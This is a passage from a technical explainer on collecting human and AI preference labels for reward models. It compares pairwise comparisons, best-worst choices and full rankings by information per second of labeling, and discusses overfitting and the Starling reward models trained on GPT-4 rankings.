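Under Plackett-Luce, the best choice is the sum over matching rankings. For A best and D worst, there are two:

$$P(A,B,C,D) + P(A,C,B,D) = 0.4083 + 0.1625 = 0.5708$$

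The loss is $-\log 0.5708 = 0.561$. With four responses, the second term adds almost no computation to training. The number of matching rankings is $(k-2)!$, or 5,040 for nine responses, but few developers would use best-worst scaling on sets that large.

Keeping only the best response's three wins is simpler, but it discards the worst choice and, when the responses are equally good, needs about 2.4 times as many labels to be as precise as the sum. The joint best-worst model is also easy to compute, and it is the right likelihood if labelers choose the most different pair. If they follow Plackett-Luce instead, it introduces a small error of its own.

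### Best and worst responses chosen by a model

No preference dataset published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have people name both the best and the worst of several chatbot responses. Community Alignment comes close, since its annotators chose from four responses. They had already read all four, so also asking for the worst would have required little extra reading. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the dataset contains 233,319 comparisons and that annotators explained their choice in 44% of them.

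However, AI models do select best and worst responses. In *West-of-N* (a blend of "best of N" and "worst of N"), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) use these selections to make extra training data for reward models. They first train a base preference model on human labels. For each new prompt, they sample 64 responses, use the base model to find the best and worst through a tournament, and add only that pair to the training data. The final reward model trains on equal amounts of human and synthetic pairs.

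The table gives their results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human labels that weren't used to train it. For the win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model trained on human preferences compared that pick with an ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
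| Plus ordinary self-training pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best of 64 against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only the best-against-worst pairs improved accuracy. Pace and colleagues attribute this partly to more accurate labels, since a model is less likely to misorder responses that are far apart in quality. With $N=2$, the base model labels every pair, including close ones, and training on its mistakes made the reward model worse. The human half of the data still contained close comparisons, which may have limited the distortion from training on extreme pairs.

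The base model's own accuracy also explains the new reward model's gain. As the teacher, the base model compared two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one separately, and it reached 72.5% on this dataset. The new reward model only matched that accuracy, but it is still useful because reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each response.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the chance of a correct label approaches at least $1-2\epsilon$ as $N$ grows. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 80%. The proof assumes that some pairs of possible responses have a nearly certain winner. The error limit must also hold for every pair, which is demanding because searching for extreme scores tends to find responses that the base model has misjudged. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk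 but saw no decline up to $N=64$. The gains were smaller on datasets where the base model was less accurate.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) did find that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest for DPO stopped helping or made results worse as they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. With 200 samples, rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate by about three percentage points when the chosen response was two standard deviations above average. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting.

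## How much information each format gives per unit of cost

A ranking gives more information than a pairwise comparison but takes longer to make. To compare the formats fairly, a developer needs the information rate, the expected information per second or per dollar of labeling.

### The ceiling for each format

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A label with $N$ possible answers gives at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average, and it gives that much only if every answer was equally likely beforehand and the labeler makes no errors.

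| Format | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-worst of 4 | 12 | 3.58 | 5 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | 4.58 | 6 |
| Ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 |

A ranking of nine items determines the order of 36 pairs but gives only 18.5 bits, because the order of many pairs follows from the others. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no answers have $2^{36}$ (about 69 billion) possible combinations, but only 362,880 of them correspond to a ranking. On average, a ranking of four gives 0.76 bits per pair, and a ranking of nine gives 0.51.

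The maximum information per label also drops when the developer can predict the answer. If a reward model already gives A a 98% chance of beating D, the labeler's answer provides at most about 0.14 bits on average. Labels on easy pairs therefore become less informative as the reward model improves.

### How much noise removes

Labelers make errors, and agreement rates give a rough idea of how many. The screened InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and each labeler finds it with probability $q$. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

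$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726, \qquad q \approx 0.84$$

The information in one comparison is then

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

This calculation assumes that labelers err independently and are equally accurate, that errors are equally likely on every pair, and that neither answer was more likely beforehand. Errors are clearly not equally likely on every pair, since people make more of them on close pairs. At the opposite extreme, labelers would always be right on 45% of pairs and guess at random on the other 55%. They would still agree 72.6% of the time, but a comparison would carry 0.45 bits on average. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives between 0.36 and 0.45 bits.

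The true figure may be lower if the errors aren't independent. For example, two labelers who both favor longer responses will often agree, even when the longer response is worse.

A developer can't just multiply a ranking's ceiling by 0.36, because noise affects each format differently. To see how much, suppose that in the running example the developer knows the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and -2 but not which response has which, and that labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model. Two labelers would then agree on 78% of randomly chosen pairs, which is close to the rates real projects report.

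| Format | Ceiling in bits | Bits after noise | Value in pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| Best-worst of 4 | 3.58 | 1.70 | 3.6 |
| Ranking of 4 | 4.58 | 1.92 | 4.0 |

In this example, best-worst scaling keeps 89% of the full ranking's information. The pair it usually leaves unordered, B and C, is also among the hardest to judge. Choosing the best of four gives as much information as one and a half pairwise comparisons, although the labeler reads four responses instead of two.

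When responses are about equally good, there are simple formulas for any list length. A pick from $j$ responses gives as much information as $2(j-1)/j$ independent comparisons. A best-of-$k$ choice is a single pick, so it is worth less than two comparisons no matter how many responses the labeler reads. Adding up the picks in a full ranking, from $k$ responses down to 2, gives

$$2(k - H_k), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

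That is 3.8 comparisons for a ranking of four and 12.3 for a ranking of nine. Splitting the rankings into pairs for training lowers these to 3.6 and 10.8.

### Seconds per bit for hotel rankings

In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how long people take to answer different kinds of questions. They gave 408 crowd workers lists of New York hotels and asked them to drag the hotels into order of preference. Each hotel was described by its guest rating, price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport.

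In one experiment, 202 workers ranked complete lists of two to ten hotels, and the fitted time was 5.33 seconds per hotel. In another, 206 workers saw ten hotels and ranked only their top $m$, which took $32.25 + 1.38m$ seconds. The next table combines these times with the ceilings in bits and the values for equally good items.

| Label | Seconds | Ceiling in bits | Seconds per bit | Value in comparisons | Seconds per comparison's worth |
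|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 10.7 | 1 | 10.7 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Ranking of 4 | 21.3 | 4.58 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Ranking of 10 | 53.3 | 21.8 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Best of 10 | 33.6 | 3.32 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 18.7 |
| Top 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 9.49 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Full rankings are the most efficient format by either measure. Choosing the best of ten looks about as efficient as a pairwise comparison by the maximum information each can give, but when the hotels are equally good, it takes 75% longer to give as much information as one pairwise comparison.

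Workers spent almost as long naming one favorite as ranking several. Zhao and colleagues suggest that workers spend most of their time reading all the descriptions and forming preferences, however many places they then have to fill. After a worker has read ten descriptions, each extra place in the ranking adds only 1.38 seconds.

They also simulated an algorithm that repeatedly asks the question expected to give the most information per dollar, choosing between pairs, best-of-ten choices and full rankings of ten. With one common measure of information, it almost always chose full rankings. With the other two, it used a mix of full rankings and pairs. It rarely asked for the best of ten under any of the three measures. Choosing questions this way cost 20% to 23.5% less than choosing them at random to reach the same accuracy.

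Workers received $0.30 for an average of 341.5 seconds of work, or $3.16 an hour, so a pair cost about 0.9 cents and a ranking of four about 1.9 cents. When pay is proportional to time, comparing the formats by dollars gives the same result as comparing them by seconds.

These times are rough. The two fits come from different workers and hotels, and they give different times for a complete ranking of ten (53 seconds in the first, 46 in the second). Zhao and colleagues also chose a straight line for simplicity, though they noted that earlier researchers had argued for a curve that rises faster. Most importantly, a worker can take in a hotel described by four numbers at a glance, but a page of text takes longer to read.

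### Why naming only the winner gains so little

Theoretical work on searching for a good item explains the poor result for best-of-ten. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study an algorithm that has $n$ items and can ask about any $k$ of them at a time. It must find an item that is nearly the best, meaning that its chance of beating the best item is above $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$, and it may fail with probability at most $\delta$. If each answer names only the winner, the number of questions must grow at least as fast as

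$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The set size $k$ doesn't appear in this bound, so in the worst case large sets are no better than pairs. If each answer ranks the top $m$ items, the bound becomes

$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and the algorithm can learn about $m$ times as fast. Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of both bounds.

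A larger set compares more responses at once, but each response has more competitors and wins less often. If a labeler picks only the best of ten equally good responses, the winner comes from a given pair only one time in five, so most labels don't help compare that pair. Ranking more places adds evidence about the responses that weren't picked first.

These bounds count questions without accounting for the time each one takes. Reading ten responses takes much longer than reading two, so in the worst case a winner-only label on a large set is less efficient per second than a pair. The extra places in a top-$m$ ranking can add little time by comparison. In the hotel experiment, asking for the top five of ten instead of only the best one raised the time from 33.6 to 39.2 seconds.

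Large sets help more when one item is far ahead of the rest. In their 2019 paper, Saha and Gopalan show that winner-only labels can then reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to $k$. The reduction depends on the average of the $k$ largest Plackett-Luce weights, scaled so that the best item has weight 1. This average is close to 1 when all the items are nearly equal and close to $1/k$ when one dominates. In the running example, it is 0.68 for pairs and 0.38 for sets of four, so showing all four responses would help somewhat if the only goal were to find A, but a reward model also has to learn how the weaker responses compare.

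Results for finding the best several items, rather than the single best, are similar. *Efficient and Accurate Top-$K$ Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) compares full rankings with winner-only labels for sets of $m$ items. The number of labels needed is proportional to $1/m$ with full rankings, but to $1 + 1/m$ with winner-only labels, so even enormous sets would need only a third fewer winner-only labels than pairs. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) gives an algorithm that chooses sets of up to $l$ items as it goes. Set size affects only one term in its bound, $n/l$, roughly the number of sets needed to show all $n$ items once. Larger sets help significantly only if that term dominates, as it can when the items are easy to tell apart.

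In reward learning, several earlier error bounds failed to improve with longer rankings or even got worse, as Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) note in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. The bound from Zhu and colleagues for fitting whole rankings, for example, gets worse as the list grows. Lee, Yi and Oh prove a bound that improves with length. With $d$ features and $T$ rankings of $k$ responses each, the error is at most on the order of $d/\sqrt{kT}$. Going from four responses per ranking to nine therefore lowers the bound by a third, as much as collecting 2.25 times as many rankings would.

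### Fewer questions but a smaller saving in time

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared formats by the number of questions and the time they take to teach a program to tell positive words from negative ones. In the simplest format, a person labels one word as positive or negative. In the selection format, the person picks the most positive or most negative word from a list and labels it. In the ranking format, the person orders the whole list and marks where the positive words end.

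Crowd workers answered timed selection and ranking questions about lists of words. The selection data include 83 people, and the ranking data include 63. For a list of $k$ words, the fitted time was $4.01 + 0.63k$ seconds for selection and $-0.32 + 4.41k$ seconds for ranking. A straight line fitted the ranking times significantly better than a purely quadratic curve.

The team then counted how many questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy, using simulated annotators whose scores for each word varied as real people's scores do. Multiplying that number by the time per question gives the total labeling time.

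| Question | Seconds per question | Questions to 75% accuracy | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | about 5,700 |
| Select from 4 and label | 6.5 | 468 | about 3,100 |
| Rank 4 and label | 17.3 | 191 | about 3,300 |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Selection took slightly less time than ranking, even though it needed about two and a half times as many questions.

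The ceilings in bits predict these savings well. They are 1 bit for a single label, 3 bits for selecting and labeling one of four words, and 6.9 bits for ranking four words and marking the boundary. Dividing the seconds per question by these ceilings predicts time savings of 50% for selection and 43% for ranking. The actual savings were 47% and 42%. One task isn't enough to show that the prediction holds generally.

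Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated how the information rate changes with list length. For ranking, it kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. For selection, it peaked at three words. Choosing from ten words gave the program more information per question than choosing from three, but less per second. Using the information rate to pick the format reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with single labels.

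The best format depended on the assumptions. Under a different model of response times, the best question was a choice between two words. Longer lists also helped less when annotators were noisier, because someone who can't reliably order similar words adds little information by ranking them.

The program also needed fewer rankings when an algorithm picked the words it was most uncertain about. It reached 75% accuracy after 196 rankings of four such words, compared with 315 rankings of four randomly chosen words. Selecting from two well-chosen words worked better than ranking two random ones. A developer might therefore gain as much from choosing better responses to compare as from changing the format.

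The study has limited relevance to reward models because its baseline was a label on one word, not a pairwise comparison, and because reading another word takes almost no time.

### When reading takes most of the time

Comparisons can lose their speed advantage over numerical ratings when annotators have to read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), which had only five participants, people took an average of 10.71 seconds to compare paintings and 27.28 seconds to rate them directly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people judge how well captions matched images and found no significant time advantage for comparisons. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption, and a comparison required roughly twice as much reading.

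The time pairwise comparison takes also depends on how many pairs people judge. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten paintings by several methods, including comparing all 45 possible pairs. Comparing every pair took longer in total than giving each painting one to five stars. Of the workers who had a favorite among the resulting rankings, 243 chose the one from their pairwise comparisons, 107 the one from stars, and 98 the one from free numerical scores. Checco and Demartini estimate that the times would be comparable if an algorithm skipped comparisons whose results it could infer. A person who ranks the paintings in one list also skips many of these comparisons.

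Chatbot responses take far longer to judge than words or hotels. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 trained annotators on 4,200 comparisons of replies in short dialogues. A comparison took an average of 56 to 57 seconds, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds, and the median was 47 to 48 seconds.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used much harder material. Four annotators compared long responses to deliberately difficult questions about documents such as news articles and research papers. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average.

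Those seven minutes still produce at most one bit. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was 0.47. If each response won half the time, that corresponds to 73.5% raw agreement and, by the earlier reasoning, 0.37 to 0.47 bits per comparison. One bit would then take roughly 15 to 19 minutes of annotator time.

CH-Wang and colleagues got more training data from the same reading by also asking annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and give reasons. This raised the average time to only 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the text before and after each rewrite formed a new training pair. Including the original comparison, this produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, because some kinds may be less useful for training than others.

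In human evaluations, the model trained on these rewrites had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for the one trained on ordinary comparisons. The rewritten responses may be better training examples, so the gain may not come from the extra labels alone. Still, once a labeler has spent several minutes reading, answering more questions about the same text can take very little extra time. Ranking four responses takes longer than comparing two because the labeler must read two more.

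### A simple cost model

Both studies of chatbot responses timed only pairs, so a model is needed to estimate how long a ranking would take. Suppose a labeler takes $p$ seconds to read the prompt, $r$ seconds to read each response, and $c$ seconds for each direct comparison after reading. The time for a ranking of $k$ responses is

$$T(k) = p + k\,r + c\,n(k)$$

where $n(k)$ is the number of direct comparisons, which is 1 for a pair and, with binary search, at most 5 for four responses and 21 for nine. Dividing the time by the value of the ranking gives the seconds needed for one comparison's worth of information. For responses of similar quality, this is:

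| Label | Seconds per comparison's worth |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | $p + 2r + c$ |
| Ranking of 4 | $0.26p + 1.04r + 1.30c$ |
| Ranking of 9 | $0.08p + 0.73r + 1.70c$ |

Longer rankings spread the reading over more information. They also need more sorting for the same amount of information, since many of their direct comparisons overlap. Ranking four responses is more efficient than comparing two if

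$$c < 2.4p + 3.1r$$

This should usually hold, because deciding between two responses seldom takes three times as long as reading one. Going from four responses to nine improves efficiency only if $c < 0.45p + 0.79r$, which is much stricter. When the prompt is very short, this condition requires the labeler to decide between two responses in less time than it takes to read one.

The next table applies the model to three cases. The times for a pair match the averages from He and colleagues and from CH-Wang and colleagues, but the split into prompt reading, response reading and deciding is invented for illustration.

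| Case | $p$, $r$, $c$ in seconds | Pair | Ranking of 4 | Ranking of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dialogue | 15, 15, 12 | 57 | 35 | 33 |
| Long text, fairly quick decision | 180, 90, 59 | 419 | 218 | 181 |
| Shorter text, hard decision | 30, 60, 269 | 419 | 421 | 504 |

Ranking four responses reduces the time by 38% in the first case and 48% in the second. Ranking nine saves only a little more, and in the second case a single ranking of nine would take 37 minutes. In the third case, comparing a pair takes as long as in the second, but most of that time goes into deciding, so ranking four responses has no advantage over comparing pairs, and ranking nine is worse.

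A developer therefore needs to know how labelers spend their time, not just how long a comparison takes. The developer can find out by timing the same labelers on sets of two and four responses. Interface logs can also help if the interface reveals the prompt and each response separately.

Under the same model, finding the best of four responses takes three direct comparisons and gives as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Best-of-four choices are therefore more efficient than pairs only if $p > 2r + 3c$, so the prompt must take longer to read than both responses in a pair. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four so that labelers wouldn't have to reread the prompt, but by this estimate that saves time only for quite long prompts.

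Best-worst scaling does better when decisions are slow. A labeler can find the best and worst of four responses with four comparisons, by comparing two pairs, then the two winners, then the two losers. With the rewards from the running example, a comparison's worth of information in the hard-decision case takes 377 seconds with best-worst scaling, 401 with a full ranking of four and 419 with a pair. Best-worst scaling beats the full ranking only when one decision takes longer than reading a response plus about a quarter of the prompt.

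The model assumes that labelers stay equally accurate as the list grows. If fatigue or rereading makes them less accurate, the advantage of rankings shrinks. In the short-dialogue case, a ranking of four could lose up to 38% of its information before it became less efficient than a pairwise comparison.

These estimates also treat a comparison on a new prompt as no more valuable than another comparison on the same prompt. If a reward model learns more from new prompts, the best list is shorter than the estimates suggest.

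## Effects on reward model accuracy and overfitting

A ranking's extra information is useful only if what the reward model learns from it also holds for new prompts. A reward model that OpenAI trained on the InstructGPT rankings overfit, meaning that it kept improving on its training data while getting worse on unseen data.

### How shuffled pairs led to overfitting

The obvious way to train on rankings is to split each one into pairs, put the pairs from every prompt into one dataset and shuffle it. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model then overfit within a single epoch, or pass over the data. They explain it as follows:

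1. Each response in a ranking of $k$ belongs to $k-1$ pairs.
2. Shuffling scatters those pairs across the epoch, so training updates the reward model on the same response up to $k-1$ separate times.
3. The reward model tends to overfit when it sees its data more than once, and one pass over shuffled pairs already repeats every response.

In the running example, A appears in three separate updates and wins each time, while D appears in three and always loses. The reward model can lower its loss by learning what makes A a good answer or by memorizing A's exact wording, and each repeat makes memorizing easier. In a ranking of nine, the top response wins in eight separate updates.

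Overfitting can raise a reward model's log loss (its average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs) without changing its accuracy. Suppose 73% of labelers prefer A to B. A reward model that correctly scores A one point higher has an average loss of 0.58 on their labels. If it exaggerates the gap to four points, it still agrees with 73% of the labels, but its average loss rises to 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring the two responses equally.

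Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all of a prompt's pairs as a single item in a batch, the group of examples used for one update. The reward model scores each response once, and training computes every pair's loss from those scores before changing anything. For a ranking of nine, the options compare like this:

| Method | Pairs used | Separate updates per response |
|---|---|---|
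| Shuffled pairs | 36 | 8 |
| All pairs in one batch item | 36 | 1 |
| Disjoint pairs | 4 | 1 (one response goes unused) |

Keeping the pairs together also takes only nine passes through the reward model, one per response. Ouyang and colleagues count 36 passes for shuffled pairs, one per pair, but it takes 72 if the model processes the two responses in a pair separately.

The final InstructGPT reward model trained for one epoch, with up to 2,304 comparisons from 64 prompts in each batch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly worsened the validation loss. The validation prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training data, so the reward model couldn't do well on them by memorizing a customer's habits.

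Ouyang and colleagues report that keeping pairs together "much improved" validation accuracy and log loss, but they give no figures. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison and published numbers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Repetition may also not be the only cause of the overfitting. With 64 prompts per batch, an epoch over InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts takes about 520 updates. With 64 shuffled pairs per batch, an epoch over 200,000 pairs would take about 3,100. OpenAI used the Adam optimizer, which largely evens out update sizes when gradients differ in size, so six times as many updates could move the reward model much further from its starting point. A clean test would give both versions the same number of updates. Whatever the cause, developers have good reason to keep pairs together because it takes less compute.

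It is also unclear whether larger reward models overfit more. *Does RLHF Scale?* found that language models did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, after training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model than with a 32-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference data. On reasoning tasks, however, the larger reward model gave better results.

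### Pairs from one prompt still overlap

Keeping pairs together stops the repeated updates, but the 36 pairs still come from one prompt, one labeler and nine texts. If the labeler misunderstood the prompt, that can affect all 36 comparisons, and a dislike of bullet points affects every comparison between a bulleted answer and a plain one. When responses are about equally good, a full batch of 2,304 comparisons has about as much information as 690 independent ones, and it covers only 64 prompts.

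Ouyang and colleagues measured part of the labeler effect by dividing their labelers into five groups, training reward models on labels from four groups and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%, so some of what the models learned was specific to the training labelers. Labels from new people could correct this, but more pairs from the same labelers would not.

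A simple model shows when the overlap matters. Suppose a reward model needs to learn how much people value brevity. The answer varies from one prompt and labeler to the next, with variance $\tau^2$, and a single independent comparison adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If each ranking is worth $m$ independent comparisons, the variance of the estimate from $n$ rankings is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

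Longer rankings increase $m$, which shrinks only the second term. Adding prompts and labelers increases $n$, which shrinks both. If labelers have time to read 1,200 responses, the options are:

| Format | Rankings $n$ | Worth per ranking $m$ | Variance if $\tau^2 = 0$ | Variance if $\tau^2 = \sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 600 | 1 | $0.0017\sigma^2$ | $0.0033\sigma^2$ |
| Rankings of 4 | 300 | 3.6 | $0.0009\sigma^2$ | $0.0043\sigma^2$ |
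| Rankings of 9 | 133 | 10.8 | $0.0007\sigma^2$ | $0.0082\sigma^2$ |

Rankings of four beat pairs only if $\tau^2$ is below $0.44\sigma^2$, and rankings of nine beat rankings of four only if $\tau^2$ is below about $0.06\sigma^2$. These thresholds are rough, because a real reward model learns many things at once and not just the value of brevity. They suggest that very long rankings are worth using only when preferences are nearly the same across prompts and labelers.

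A developer who already has rankings can test whether new prompts improve validation accuracy more than extra responses per prompt. The developer trains one reward model on half the prompts with all their responses, and another on all the prompts with half the responses to each. Both models train on the same number of responses, so their validation accuracy can be compared directly.

### Spending labels on prompts or on responses

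*Does RLHF Scale?* comes closest to this test. It enlarged a mathematics dataset in two ways. The first kept all 11,000 questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The second kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the total to all of them. Both start at about 55,000 solutions.

Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question, especially when the model picked from 64. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

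This experiment only labeled each solution as correct or incorrect, so it involved no rankings and no differences in taste between labelers. Its results show the value of varied questions, but may understate the benefit of new prompts when labelers disagree. However, the 40th solution to a question probably teaches a reward model much less than the third or fourth, so the experiment is weak evidence against rankings of four responses.

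*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, which favored more responses per prompt, covered this lower range of two to four, but it evaluated fine-tuned language models rather than reward models.

Research on search engines gives a similar answer to the mathematics experiment. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) describes models that learn to find relevant passages for a query. The researchers kept the total number of relevant passages in the training data fixed and compared four ways to spread them:

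- one passage for every query
- two passages for half of the queries
- three passages for a third of them
- four passages for a quarter of them

The quality of the top search results fell as the number of passages per query rose. The researchers recommend covering more queries when people do the labeling, and increasing both queries and passages when a language model can do it cheaply. These results are only an analogy for reward models, because a search model learns which passages fit a query, not which of two good answers people prefer.

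*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers evidence on how much these effects matter in large datasets. The researchers trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for human labelers and define the true reward. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and split them into 300 pairs, using each response only once. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts and trained for one pass.

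They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and measured how far the true reward rose above average. The highest gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the one in $\sqrt{\log M}$.

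On the fitted curve, half of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes within the first 10,000. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, adds only a tenth. A ranking format that doubled the number of useful comparisons in a dataset of that size would probably bring a similarly small improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from more prompts or more pairs, because every prompt had 300 pairs.

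Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain. Their proof starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ responses is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and even perfect labels can't raise that limit.

By the same reasoning, 600 pairs and 300 rankings of four have the same limit, because both cover 1,200 responses. The rankings' extra comparisons can help the reward model get closer to that limit but can't change it. However, the theory treats each response's quality as unrelated to its text, which is an important omission because reward models learn from the text.

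### How different the compared responses are

The choice of which responses to compare can matter as much as the number of comparisons. Sun and colleagues tested this in over 12,000 training runs, using six language models to write responses to two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They took labels from existing reward models and deliberately added errors. They then scored each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses.

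Some reward models learned from comparisons between responses to different prompts, such as an answer about cooking and an answer about tax. With 40,000 labels, these models did better than those trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Labelers make fewer mistakes when comparing responses to different prompts because those responses tend to differ more in quality. In a case that Sun and colleagues work out, a labeler gets 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If average quality varies from prompt to prompt as much as quality varies among responses to the same prompt, the same labeler would get 72.5% of different-prompt pairs right.

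They tested this explanation by sampling ten responses per prompt and choosing pairs in two ways. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, the labels often produced reward models that were barely useful, and comparing responses across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, same-prompt pairs worked well and comparing across prompts added much less. Two randomly sampled responses to a prompt typically differed about as much as the two middle-ranked ones, so ordinary same-prompt pairs may often be too similar to train a reward model well.

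The reward models that supplied the labels can score any answer, but human labelers would struggle to compare answers to different prompts. Some of the larger gap also comes from one prompt being easier than the other, a difference that doesn't help a reward model choose between answers to the same prompt.

The result is still relevant to rankings because a ranking of several responses usually includes some that are far apart, along with close ones. A developer who collects only pairs can get a similar benefit by choosing responses that differ more, as several projects already do.

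Sun and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the error rate from 5% to 38%. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler method that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the simpler method did better with more errors, and its performance fell less as errors increased. The agreement rate for InstructGPT's screened labelers implies an error rate of roughly 16%, which is in the range where the simpler method did better.

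These reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each response as input. They had much less capacity to memorize text than a full language model, so the runs don't test OpenAI's explanation for overfitting.

### Starling and the Nectar rankings

The best-known public reward models trained on whole rankings are Starling-RM-7B-alpha and Starling-RM-34B. Both were trained on Nectar, a dataset of seven-way rankings made by GPT-4. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports that Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. Each ranking contains 21 pairs, which makes about 3.8 million pairs in total. The responses came from several models, including GPT-4 itself. The team had to work around GPT-4's tendency to favor the first and second responses it saw.

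In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe training with the Plackett-Luce loss on complete rankings of seven responses. Two of them, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, had earlier co-written the theoretical comparison of that loss with splitting rankings into pairs. The loss is computed from the scores of all seven responses at once, so training keeps each ranking together and avoids the repeated updates that led to overfitting in the InstructGPT work.

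The larger model put the better response first more often on all three of the team's tests:

| Test | Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes between chatbots | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Truthful against false answers | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safe against unsafe answers | 76.7% | 78.2% |

These results show that the Plackett-Luce loss can produce a capable reward model, but not that it works better than training on pairs. The team reports no model trained on the same rankings split into pairs. Comparing the two Starling models doesn't show the effect of the loss either, because both used the same kind of loss and they differ in size and starting model.

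Having GPT-4 make the rankings also limits what the models can learn. The team warns that Starling-RM-34B probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer responses and certain formats. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge caps the quality of Nectar. They put that accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which the better response is known. A seven-way ranking repeats a systematic bias in many of its 21 pairs. For example, if GPT-4 favors longer responses, the longest one may win all six of its comparisons because of its length.

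Many later developers have used only pairs. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, for example, were trained only on pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss. When they were released in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Based on their experiments, the developers attributed this to the quality of the data as well as its quantity, and found that human labels and human-guided AI labels both helped.

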